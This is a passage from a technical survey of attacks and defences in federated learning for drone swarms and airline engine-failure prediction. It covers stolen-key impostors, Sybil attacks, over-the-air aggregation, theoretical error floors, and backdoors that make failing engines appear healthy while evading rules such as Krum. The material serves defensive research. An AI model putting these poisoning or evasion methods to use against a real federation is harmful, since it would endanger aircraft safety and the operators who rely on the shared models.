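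Throttle also stalls if one drone crashes. A round ends, and the weights reset, only when every client has reported, so the round never ends and the other drones' weights shrink until the model practically stops changing. The server would need a time limit after which it stops counting missing drones, and that brings back the problem of a malicious majority among those that remain.

In a scheme simulated by Cheriguene and colleagues, the server favors fast drones with a good record of completing rounds, and separately checks for malicious ones by comparing the directions of their updates. The second check is essential because choosing by reliability alone could increase the share of malicious drones among those selected. A malicious drone can have an excellent link, and repeated jamming will give an honest drone a poor record.

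### Forced disconnections on a drone testbed

In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) tested disconnections on physical hardware, using small computers on the ground in place of drones. The clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, and the server combined their updates with FedAvg. Midway through the run, the researchers forced a growing share of the clients offline, reaching 80 per cent on ten Raspberry Pi boards and 60 per cent on seven faster Jetson boards.

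| Testbed and client data | Final accuracy, undisturbed | With disconnections | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, similar | 57.0% | 49.8% | 7.2 |
| Raspberry Pi, dissimilar | 55.4% | 39.6% | 15.8 |
| Jetson, similar | 73.4% | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Jetson, dissimilar | 76.3% | 68.4% | 7.9 |

No client sent false updates in this part of the study, so the disconnections alone caused the damage. They did more harm when clients held dissimilar data, because losing one client can remove most of the examples of one kind. In another run, the researchers removed two clients that together held 31 per cent of the data, each with more than half of the training images of one class. Final accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model needed seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50 per cent. Sabo and colleagues conclude that losing such clients is worse than losing randomly chosen clients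 with as much data, but they don't report a run with random losses for comparison.

Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The undisturbed Jetson model did better with dissimilar data than with similar data, the opposite of what one would expect, and that gap was at least as large as the 2.3-point loss. The 15.8-point loss is hard to dismiss as chance. Sabo and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on the Jetson boards partly to the boards' computing power, but those boards also faced a milder attack.

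The researchers then tested a stolen identity in a federation of five Raspberry Pi clients. The connections were encrypted and each client had its own secret key, but the attacker already had a copy of one. While the key's owner was connected, the server refused the impostor because it allowed only one session per key. After the researchers forced the real client offline, the server accepted the impostor about one round later and used its updates in the last two of the five rounds. The server logged a routine dropout and no failed login.

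The model kept improving during those two rounds, so the test confirms that an impostor's updates can enter the model but does not measure how much damage they could do. Sabo and colleagues reported the weakness to the developers of Flower, the federated-learning software they used.

The Wi-Fi network also had management-frame protection switched off. The disconnection method worked because, without this setting, the network didn't authenticate the messages that control a device's connection. Switching the protection on would not stop radio jamming or an ordinary loss of signal, and either could give an impostor the same opening. The tests didn't include flight, changing distances between drones or a robust aggregation rule.

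### Why fake and stolen identities defeat any limit on f

A stolen key does more damage than a lost link because it removes an honest client and adds a malicious one. In the swarm with three malicious drones out of ten, attackers need to cut the links of four honest drones before false updates make up half the total. They can reach the same share by stealing the keys of two honest drones, which makes five of the ten updates false.

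The attackers could also mount a Sybil attack by adding four fake drones, making seven of the fourteen clients malicious. Choosing a larger $f$ doesn't help the operator. If creating identities takes no effort, the attackers can keep adding them until malicious clients outnumber honest ones.

The limit on $f$ therefore has to come from outside the aggregation rule. Someone must check each drone before giving it a key and cancel the keys of drones that go missing. This is easier for a few airlines with contracts than for a swarm that adds drones while operating. Cancelling a key also takes time, and the impostor in the test needed only about a minute.

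Authentication proves that a client has the right key but, as Sabo and colleagues point out, not that it is the original device or that nobody has tampered with it. They suggest hardware attestation, in which a device provides cryptographic evidence of its identity and state, but leave the design and testing to future work. In the meantime, a server could at least exclude a returning client's updates until the operator has confirmed where the drone is.

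A record of past behaviour can help against a client that attacks repeatedly. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, give each client a reputation $r$, which the server updates after every round:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \rho\, r_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\,\phi$$

The score $\phi$ is 1 for an update close to the geometric median and falls to 0 for one far away, and $\rho$ determines how slowly the reputation changes. The server weights each update by $r\phi$. In a test on data from a 5G network, this method reached 98.7 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 84.8 per cent for a version without reputations.

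The method doesn't require a value for $f$, but it still depends on an honest majority, because enough fake clients can move the geometric median. Sheikhi and colleagues also warn that an attacker may behave well until it has earned trust. An attacker with a stolen key could skip that stage, because it would take over the real client's reputation. If registration is easy, an attacker with a bad reputation can come back under a new name.

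### When the server receives only a sum

Drones that share a radio channel normally take turns, so twenty drones need twenty time slots to send their updates. With over-the-air computation they need only one. All the drones transmit at once, each with a signal whose strength represents the number it is sending, and the signals add up on their way to the receiver. Each drone first adjusts its signal to compensate for its own link, and drones with very weak links sit out the round. In the model of Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, the server receives

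$$y = c\sum_k \delta_k + z$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor and $z$ is radio noise. Dividing by $c$ and by the number of drones gives the average, plus some noise.

This saves much radio time, but it leaves the server with only a plain average. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* that the server cannot apply Krum directly, because it has no individual updates to compare. Authentication codes don't work here either, since the server never receives a separate message from each drone. Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates, but its purpose is privacy.

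Sifaou and Li's remedy is to divide the drones at random into $G$ groups in each round. Each group transmits in its own time slot, and the server takes the geometric median of the group averages. In the worst case every malicious drone is in a different group, so the method requires $f < G/2$. For twenty drones, the choice looks like this:

| Arrangement | Time slots | Malicious drones tolerated |
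|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0 |
| Five groups of four | 5 | 2 |
| Ten groups of two | 10 | 4 |
| Each drone separately | 20 | 9 |

Dissimilar data reduce the tolerance further. To even out the differences, the server averages randomly chosen sets of $s$ group results before it takes the median. One false result can then affect up to $s$ averages, and the requirement becomes $f < G/(2s)$. With ten groups and $s=2$, the method tolerates two malicious drones instead of four.

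In a simulation with dissimilar handwritten digits, 20 groups and five attackers, this extra step raised a neural network's accuracy from 68 to 93 per cent with $s=2$ and to 96 per cent with $s=3$. The proof covers fewer than five attackers for both values of $s$, so the attack was evidently not the worst possible one.

Random grouping wastes honest updates, because four malicious drones can spoil four pairs, whereas they would spoil only two if the server could pair them with each other. Yao and colleagues keep a reputation for each device and use it to form the groups and set the weights. In their simulations, this worked better than random grouping and needed only a few groups. But the server still receives only group totals, so it has to judge each device by the groups that device has been in. The server also checks those totals using an approach like FLTrust, which requires it to hold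 trusted data.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) avoids groups by calculating the geometric median with Weiszfeld's algorithm. In each iteration, all the devices transmit their weighted models and their weights at the same time, and the server divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the weights to get the next estimate of the median. Like Pillutla and colleagues' version for secure aggregation, this takes several transmissions per round and relies on every device to calculate its own weight honestly.

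## When honest airlines differ: the limit on every rule

Suppose five airlines send values for one parameter: 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Two of the five are Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which. If the two 1s are false, the honest average is 0. If two of the 0s are false, the honest values are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so a rule has to return the same result in both. No number is closer than 1/3 to both 0 and 2/3, so every rule misses the honest average by at least 1/3 in one of the two cases.

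Unlike in the case of two airlines against two, the honest airlines here have a majority, but they may disagree with each other. Suppose the parameter responds to fan wear, and two airlines send different values from the other three. The two might be honest airlines that have seen fans fail, while the other three have only had compressor faults, or they might be attackers pretending to have seen fan failures. If the two groups' values differed by 0.1 instead of 1, the unavoidable error would be a tenth as large.

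The median returns 0, which is correct if the 1s are false but off by 2/3 if two of the 0s are. The plain mean returns 0.4, which is off by 0.4 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The mean's worst error is smaller than the median's, but only because these attackers sent nothing more extreme than an honest airline might.

The lower limit on the robustness constant $\kappa$ follows from the same example. The three zeros could be the whole honest group, so a robust rule has to return 0. If the honest values are really 0, 1 and 1, the squared error is 4/9 and their variance is 2/9. The ratio is 2, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for five clients and two Byzantine ones.

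### An error that training cannot remove

More rounds of training do not help. Let each airline's loss be $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that suits its own engines. The five airlines' values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The updates are the same in both cases in every round, so the server can never tell the cases apart. The safest choice is $w = 1/3$, which leaves the honest airlines' average loss 1/18 above its minimum in either case.

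Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that every training algorithm faces an error of this kind. Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient of honest client $i$'s loss, and $\bar g(w)$ the average over the set $H$ of $n-f$ honest clients. Suppose that for every model $w$

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2$$

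$G$ measures heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients. For any algorithm, there are training problems on which the squared length of $\bar g$ at the final model is at least of order $(f/n)\,G^2$. A fully trained model would have $\bar g = 0$, so this bound is a floor on the error. The floor doubles if the Byzantine share $f/n$ doubles and quadruples if $G$ doubles.

A fixed $G$ does not fit many ordinary models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients, one with the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and one whose loss does not depend on $w$ at all. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, and the difference grows without limit as $w$ does. The researchers therefore let the permitted spread grow with the average gradient:

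$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert \bar g(w)\rVert^2$$

In their example the spread and the squared average gradient are both $w^2/4$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$.

With this definition, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This is the breakdown point. Below it, the honest clients' average loss can still end up above its minimum by at least

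$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl[\,n-2f-B^2 f\,\bigr]}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply that loss curves upwards around its minimum. The five-airline example has $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 2/9$, and the formula gives exactly 1/18.

With $B=0$ the breakdown point is one half, as before. With $B=1$ it is one third, as an example with three airlines shows. Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare fault. Airline 1's updates pull it towards 0, airline 2's pull it towards 1,000, and airline 3 has never had the fault, so its gradient is zero. One of the three is Byzantine. If airline 2 is Byzantine, the correct value is 0, and if airline 1 is, the correct value is 1,000. Airline 3 is honest in both cases, but its zero gradient doesn't help tell them apart. The 1,000 could be any number, so the error has no limit.

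The breakdown point comes, in other words, when the attackers are as numerous as the honest clients that have relevant data. If a share $p$ of the honest clients have such data and agree with one another, and the rest have zero gradients, then $B^2 = (1-p)/p$. That gives:

| Honest clients with relevant data | $B$ | Breakdown point | Clients needed for one Byzantine | For two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
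| All | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 5 |
| Half | 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 7 |
| One in five | 2 | 1/6 | 7 | 13 |
| One in ten | 3 | 1/11 | 12 | 23 |

These are the minimum sizes for any guarantee, and the error floor is high near them. They are hard to meet in aviation, where federations are small and some faults are rare. In the six-client engine test, the two attackers are exactly one third of the clients.

Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added attackers that reversed their updates. Even with the mixing step described below, the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, well short of one half.

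They also proved how well a robust rule can do. If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, gradient descent with the rule brings the average squared length of $\bar g$ down to

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

With the smallest possible $\kappa$, this has the same order and the same breakdown point as the lower bound. Real rules have a larger $\kappa$. For 20 clients, two of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean has $\kappa = 0.84$, so the proof covers values of $B^2$ up to about 1.2, while the theoretical limit is 8. The proof doesn't cover the trimmed mean between those values, but nobody has shown that the rule fails there.

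Later work has tightened the limits without removing them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs pairs of training problems with different solutions for which a robust rule returns the same result at every step. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that the bound $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is tight. Its proof uses a rule whose permitted error is always in the same direction, so the errors add up and training optimizes a skewed objective. A better guarantee would need to use some property of the rule besides $\kappa$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) keeps the same breakdown point but links $B$ to how similarly the clients' losses curve, which may be easier to reason about than gradients at every possible model.

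If $G=0$, the floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the true optimum, provided that $B$ and the Byzantine share are small enough. $G$ is zero when a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same model, so a false update stands out late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of modern deep learning, but the results with honest clients show that the small network in the engine study did not behave this way.

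### Attacks hidden in the honest spread

An attacker can exploit the same ambiguity, and can do more damage when honest airlines' values are further apart. Suppose five honest airlines send 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, so the average and median are both 1.0. Two attackers then each send 0.5, which doesn't look suspicious because an honest airline sent 0.2, and the median drops to 0.6. If the honest values were ten times closer together and the attackers moved in proportion, the median would drop only to 0.96.

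Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg built the attack "a little is enough" on this idea in 2019. The attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest updates, then all send an update slightly to one side of the average. One round does little damage, but repeating the same small push every round can eventually ruin the model. Fang and colleagues instead tailored each attack to a particular rule.

Momentum is a weaker defence when airlines' data differ than when they are similar. It helps to expose an attacker's steady push, but it also preserves the steady difference between an airline with fan faults and one without. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against these attacks on dissimilar data.

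They also designed the mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the update of one honest client. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because they are real updates from real data. The copies give that client extra weight, at the expense of clients whose data differ from its own. In a test with five attackers among 25 clients, where each honest client held only some of the digits, Krum reached 37 per cent accuracy and plain averaging reached 93 per cent.

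Most attacks of this kind need the attackers to share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one that does not. Each compromised client starts from its own honest update and shifts it in a direction fixed in advance, by an amount meant to stay within the normal range. The client estimates that range from the successive shared models it already receives. In tests on six benchmark datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks, but a trusted dataset at the server helped against it.

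This makes Krum's success against two engine operators who attacked separately less reassuring. Mouri and colleagues consider collusion unrealistic among established organisations, because an attacker would have to breach several secure networks and coordinate them without being noticed. Malware that acts independently on each machine needs no such coordination, and several airlines that install the same maintenance software could all receive it in one compromised update. None of the engine studies discussed here tested such an attack.

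### Averaging before the robust rule

Two remedies make the updates more alike before the server applies the robust rule. In the first, bucketing, the server shuffles the updates each round, divides them into groups of $s$, and applies the rule to the group averages. Suppose nine honest airlines send five 0s and four 1s. The median is 0, so the four airlines that sent 1 have no influence. If the server forms three groups of three that average 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the median is 1/3, much closer to the true average of 0.44. The groups change each round, so over time every airline influences the result.

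Karimireddy and colleagues proved that groups of $s$ reduce the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$ but can also multiply the Byzantine share by $s$. They tested $s=2$ on handwritten digits with dissimilar clients. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The columns without an attack come from data in which some digits were much rarer than others.

| Rule | No attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
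|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing recovered most of what the two medians had lost on the rare digits. Centred clipping worked almost as well without it, presumably because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. The researchers therefore recommend centred clipping for practical use, but someone has to choose its radius, and they list choosing it automatically as an open problem.

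Bucketing leaves small federations with few groups. Four airlines in pairs make two groups, so a single attacker spoils half of them. Five or six airlines make three groups, so a median can tolerate one attacker but not two.

Nearest-neighbour mixing is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the earlier example with four honest updates near (1, 2) and a false one at (−10, −20), each honest update is averaged with the other three. All four become (1.05, 2.0), the exact honest average, and the median returns that value. Without mixing, the median was (1.0, 2.0).

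In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that this step reduces $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ for rules such as the median and Krum, provided the Byzantine share stays below one half by a fixed margin. Without mixing, $\kappa$ cannot fall below one third for these rules. The researchers also criticise bucketing because its guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings, and an unlucky grouping can be much worse. Mixing requires a value for $f$ and the distances between all pairs of updates, which is no burden with a few airlines.

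Neither remedy can settle the case that opened this section. With 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and $f=2$, mixing leaves each 0 unchanged and replaces each 1 with the average of 1, 1 and 0, so the server now has 0, 0, 0, 2/3 and 2/3. The two possible honest averages are 0 and 2/3, and the server still cannot tell which is correct.

### Learning how much each client should count

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object that most defences treat all the clients they keep as equal. Once a rule has excluded some clients, the rest may hold few examples of one kind, and equal weights do nothing to correct that. Their method, FedLAW, trains the weights along with the model:

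$$\min_{w,\,\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i L_i(w), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1,\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le t$$

Here $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and at most $s$ of the weights can be nonzero. If the cap on each weight is $t = 1/(n-f)$ and $s = n-f$, the method must exclude $f$ clients and weight the others equally. A higher cap $t$ lets the remaining weights vary.

One training step works like this:

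1. The server sends the current model, and the clients return their gradients.
2. The server combines the gradients with the current weights to make a trial model, and sends that out.
3. Each client returns its loss and its gradient on the trial model.
4. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients point the same way as the combined gradient on the trial model, and lowers the weights of those with high losses. It then sets all but the $s$ largest to zero and adjusts the rest to respect the cap.
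5. It updates the model with the new weights.

Each step of FedLAW takes two exchanges with the clients instead of one, but the researchers found it more accurate than other methods after the same total number of exchanges. It outperformed Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median in one test on handwritten digits, where 40 per cent of the 200 clients were malicious and the data differed strongly between clients.

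The proof needs $n \geq 2f+2$, so four airlines would be enough to tolerate one attacker. It also assumes that no false update is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by shortening long updates. The error bound still includes the differences between honest clients' gradients and between their losses. Larger batches of data remove only the sampling noise.

Step 4 reduces an airline's weight when its loss is high. An airline whose engines fail in an unusual way will probably have a high loss, because the shared model predicts those failures badly. An attacker can avoid the reduction by reporting a loss of zero. The cap limits the damage in both cases, but a method meant to protect under-represented data could still give the airline with unusual failures less influence.

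### When plain averaging does better

If attackers can do only limited harm, a defence may do more harm than it prevents. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that train on wrong labels but otherwise follow the procedure exactly. Their sensor readings or images are genuine, which limits how large the false gradient can be.

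Let $\delta = f/n$ be the share of poisoned clients and $A$ the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. Averaging everything moves the result by at most $\delta A$. For a robust rule, the error can reach $\rho\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the greatest distance of any honest client from the honest average and

$$\rho \ \ge\ \min\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\,1\right)$$

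If one client in ten is poisoned, the plain mean's error is at most $0.1A$, and the best bound a robust rule can guarantee is $0.125\xi$. At four in ten, these bounds are $0.4A$ and $\xi$. The mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, meaning that honest clients differ from one another at least as much as the poisoned ones differ from them. Peng and colleagues prove that in this case no algorithm that treats all clients alike can improve on the mean's order of error.

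The experiments used ten clients, one with flipped labels. When each client held a single class of images, plain averaging was the most accurate method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it was less accurate than without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. But when the clients had similar data, averaging was clearly the least accurate method on a simple digit classifier. In a finer comparison on MNIST, averaging was the most accurate only at the most extreme levels of dissimilarity between clients' data.

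*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that arbitrary Byzantine updates harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned training data does.

The engine results support this only in part. On the harder engine data, Krum did worse than FedAvg against reversed failure labels, but the median did better than FedAvg in all three versions of that test. The fleets probably did not differ enough for averaging to beat the median. To rely on averaging, an airline federation would also have to be sure that nobody can do more than mislabel engines. One client can destroy the average by multiplying its update by −10, and this proof does not cover false readings from a broken probe.

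### Engine fleets with different faults

Honest differences can spoil a shared engine model without any attacker. Mitra and colleagues measured this in their four-client federation, where two fleets have only compressor faults and two also have fan faults. They report how much of the gap between isolated and pooled training a method closes:

$$\frac{17.92 - \text{RMSE}}{17.92 - 13.77}\times 100\%$$

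Clients training alone had an average error of 17.92 cycles, and one model trained on all the data had an error of 13.77. FedAvg's error was 17.95, so it widened the gap by 0.7 per cent. When four clients instead had similar engines, all from FD001, FedAvg closed 86 per cent of the corresponding gap. Differences between fleets, rather than a software fault, must therefore explain most of the lost benefit.

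However, the −0.7 per cent comes from a single run. FedAvg averaged 16.6 cycles over five runs elsewhere in the study, which would close about 32 per cent of the gap. Averaging gained much less than it does with similar fleets, but it is too strong to say that it gained nothing.

The researchers then gave each client its own output layers, using a method named FedRep. The shared part of the network turns sensor readings into a summary of the engine's condition. Two small output layers turn that summary into an RUL estimate and a warning of imminent failure. In each round, a client:

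1. receives the shared part and freezes it, then trains its own output layers for one pass over its data;
2. freezes the output layers and trains the shared part for one pass;
3. sends the server only the update to the shared part.

The private layers have just 130 of the model's 30,018 parameters. Even so, the error fell to 15.0 cycles, closing 69.9 ± 6.4 per cent of the gap over three runs. The other remedies did less:

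| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Private output layers (FedRep) | 69.9% ± 6.4 |
| Private output layers plus clustering | 66.9% ± 6.6 |
| Penalty for moving far from the shared model (FedProx) | 21.0% ± 13.1 |
| Weights based on validation results | 10.4% ± 6.9 |
| FedAvg, one run | −0.7% |

Clustering added nothing because, after a short warm-up, the algorithm put all four clients in the same group. Their updates to the shared part of the model were evidently similar enough to group together once each client had its own output layers. This is encouraging for robust aggregation, which works better on similar updates, but the grouping threshold was loose and the study does not report $G$ or $B$.

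The 70 per cent figure somewhat overstates FedRep's performance. Mitra and colleagues tested each FedRep client only on its own kind of engine, which they acknowledge is easier than the pooled test behind the 17.92. Isolated training had an error of about 15.0 cycles for compressor faults and 18.0 for the mixed fleets, compared with FedRep's 14.7 and 15.4. On that comparison the average gain is about 1.5 cycles instead of 2.9, and the mixed fleets got nearly all of it. The compressor-only airlines did gain a lot relative to FedAvg, whose error of 17.0 on their engines left them worse off than if they had trained alone.

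On engines that fly under six operating conditions, FedRep's advantage over FedAvg shrank to 0.7 cycles (19.6 compared with 20.3), well within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that most of the difficulty with these engines lies within each fleet, while private layers only address differences between fleets.

FedRep avoids part of the impossibility problem by requiring less agreement between airlines. Airlines that need different output layers can have them, and the server has to reconcile only the rest of the model. FedRep does not defend against attackers, because a false update can still enter the shared part.

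### Discarding an honest airline with rare faults

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a server cannot be sure whether a "weird" update is an attack or comes from a client with valuable specialised data. A robust rule reduces the unusual client's influence in either case. If that client is the only airline that has seen a certain fan blade fail, the shared model may never learn the warning signs.

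The usual accuracy figures can hide this. Suppose one engine in twenty has the rare fault, and excluding the airline raises the error on those engines from 15 to 40 cycles while the error on the others stays at 15. The overall RMSE rises only from 15 to 17.1. Krum caused a rise of about that size in the engine study with every client honest, and few people would take it for a dangerous failure. Mitra and colleagues' single FedAvg run shows a similar imbalance in the warnings of imminent failure. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with missed failures and false alarms, was 0.96 for compressor-only engines but 0.73 for the mixed ones. FedRep raised the score for the mixed engines to 0.90.

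Attackers can make a rule more likely to exclude an unusual honest airline. In the engine tests, Krum ignored both operators with fan faults, probably because one was malicious and that left the other isolated. Mimicry could have the same effect, because a few attackers that copy a typical airline make the unusual one look even more unusual, even though every update the server receives is genuine.

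Private output layers would reduce the harm to the excluded airline, because it can still fit them to its own failures. They would not help another airline that first encounters the fault next year, and helping such airlines is the main reason to share a model. The excluded airline also has less reason to stay in the federation, and if it leaves, the federation loses its failure records.

One more fact, such as a workshop report confirming the fan failures, would make the five numbers at the start of this section easy to interpret. When an airline's updates are persistently unusual, the operator could therefore ask for inspection records and limit the updates' influence in the meantime instead of discarding them. This is practical with a handful of airlines but not with a thousand drones, where the operator has to accept that the rule will sometimes exclude an honest drone's updates.

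## Backdoors that leave measured accuracy unchanged

An airline that tests a shared model on ordinary engine records will notice most of the attacks described so far, because they raise the model's error. The same test will miss a backdoor, which causes errors only on inputs that contain the attacker's pattern.

To plant a backdoor, a client adds the trigger pattern to some of its own training examples, labels them with the answer it wants, and then trains as agreed. Its update looks ordinary because most of its data are genuine and it doesn't scale up the update.

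The honest clients' updates do little to remove the backdoor, because their records don't contain the trigger pattern. Suppose one parameter controls the model's response to that pattern. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which is only noise, and the attacker sends 1. The mean is 0.25, a quarter of the attacker's value. The median is 0.05, which is much smaller but still in the attacker's direction, and small shifts can add up over fifty rounds.

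The proofs behind the robust aggregation rules limit only the average loss on honest clients' data. The backdoor's trigger pattern is not in those data, so a model can meet the limit and still contain a backdoor.

A backdoor can leave the RMSE almost unchanged even if its pattern appears in the test records. Suppose the pattern appears in one record in 10,000, and the model is wrong by 110 cycles on that record. The RMSE then rises only from 16.60 to 16.64 cycles. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the pattern on which the model gives the output the attacker chose.

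### Failing engines reported as healthy

Mitra and colleagues tested a backdoor in their simulated federation of four engine operators. The malicious operator put an unusual sensor pattern into part of its training data and labelled those records as healthy. The researchers then added the pattern to test records from engines within 30 cycles of failure and counted how often the model gave no warning.

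Under FedAvg, the model missed 94.9 per cent of these engines. On unaltered records, its RMSE was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without an attack, and its failure warnings had a normal-looking F1 score of 0.89. The F1 score fell to 0.09 when the pattern was present.

A significance test found no difference between the two RMSE figures, but with only five runs it could not have reached the usual 5 per cent level however large the difference was. The gap of 0.3 cycles is smaller than the variation between runs, which is more informative than the test result.

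The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs, with one malicious operator in each setting.

| Setting | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 6.4 |
| Six clients | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| Four clients, harder data | 99.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 16.1 |

With six clients, the attacker's weight falls from a quarter to a sixth, which roughly halved its success under FedAvg. On the harder data, from engines that fly under six operating conditions, the median gave almost no protection.

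FedAvg's RMSE under attack was 20.0 cycles, slightly lower than without an attack, while Krum's was 27.3. An operator comparing only those numbers would have picked FedAvg, whose model missed practically every failing engine with the pattern.

Some of Krum's remaining 16.1 per cent attack success rate may be ordinary mistakes. This rate counts every failing engine that the model misses when the pattern is present, including those it would have missed anyway, and Mitra and colleagues don't report the rate for a model trained without an attacker. On the harder data, Krum's F1 score was slightly higher with the pattern (0.73) than without it (0.69). With four clients and the easier data, two of the five Krum runs had an attack success rate of zero, so ordinary mistakes probably explain very little of FedAvg's 94.9 per cent.

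Mitra and colleagues say that Krum succeeded because the poisoned update was distinctive enough to reject consistently, but their results leave some doubt about this. Krum almost certainly never used the false updates from three other attacks, which all ended with the same error of 23.8 cycles. The backdoor ended with an error of 19.6 cycles, so Krum must have chosen differently in at least some rounds. It may have occasionally selected the attacker's update, or that update, being nearly normal, may have been close enough to the update from the other operator with fan faults to improve that operator's score.

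The attacker was also always in a fleet with both kinds of fault. An attacker in one of the two compressor-only fleets would have had an honest neighbour with similar engines, so Krum might have selected the attacker's update more often.

The study covers only planting the backdoor. To use it, someone would also have to make the pattern appear in a particular engine's readings. Mitra and colleagues have not checked the pattern against real engine data. A faulty temperature probe might produce a similar pattern, which would be dangerous even if the attacker did nothing more.

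### Why private output layers did not keep the backdoor out

FedRep, in which each airline keeps its own output layers, had handled honest differences between fleets well. It might also help keep out backdoors, since honest airlines train those layers only on clean data. Mitra and colleagues cite image studies in which private layers partly protected honest clients.

On the engine data, the private layers did not stop the backdoor. The attack success rate averaged 63 per cent for the honest airlines, about the same as the attacker's 62 per cent. The backdoor was in the shared part of the network, which produced similar summaries for a failing engine with the trigger pattern and a healthy engine. The private layers interpreted this summary correctly and so gave no warning. They were trained on clean records, from which they could not learn to correct the error.

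The five runs ranged from 14 to 100 per cent. In the 14 per cent run, the selected model came from round 11, while in the two worst runs it came from rounds 45 and 47. Mitra and colleagues conclude that the poisoning had affected the early models less. An airline could not rely on this, because it could not choose its round the way the researchers did.

They then applied Krum to the updates of the shared part and kept the output layers private. The attack success rate fell to 2.8 per cent. It was 4.2 per cent with six clients and 14.7 per cent on the harder data. Krum usually selected an update from an honest client, so the private layers received a sound summary of the engine's condition.

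The private layers seem to have added little protection. Krum alone had rates of 6.4, 3.4 and 16.1 per cent in the same three settings, and the differences from the combined runs are well within the variation between runs. Early stopping may have helped slightly, since all five combined runs with four clients took their best model from rounds 14 to 22. But it can't explain most of the improvement, because one FedRep run without Krum was already at 60 per cent in round 21, while the combined run that stopped at round 22 was at 4 per cent.

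Adding Krum to FedRep raised RMSE under attack by about 1.8 cycles, from 15.8 to 17.6. Airlines that trained alone had an average error of roughly 16.5 cycles on their own kinds of engine, so the protected federation was less accurate than training alone. An airline that trains alone also can't receive a backdoor from a partner. Mitra and colleagues expect a larger network to reduce this loss of accuracy, but they have not tested one.

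### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attacker in these tests used one fixed pattern and did not try to get past Krum. Mitra and colleagues call this the most important caveat on their results. They cite a 2026 attack by Foroughi and colleagues that changed only the few layers that matter most to the backdoor. It succeeded on up to 97 per cent of inputs and got past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME, a defence that combines clustering, clipping and added noise.

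*Hammer and Anvil* tests seven defences more systematically on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its attackers know the defence, its settings and every honest update before they send their own. One such client among twenty achieved an attack success rate of 97 per cent under Krum. FLAME failed with two malicious clients, and the most resistant defence failed with four. This is a worst case, but Krum's 6.4 per cent on engines came from the opposite extreme.

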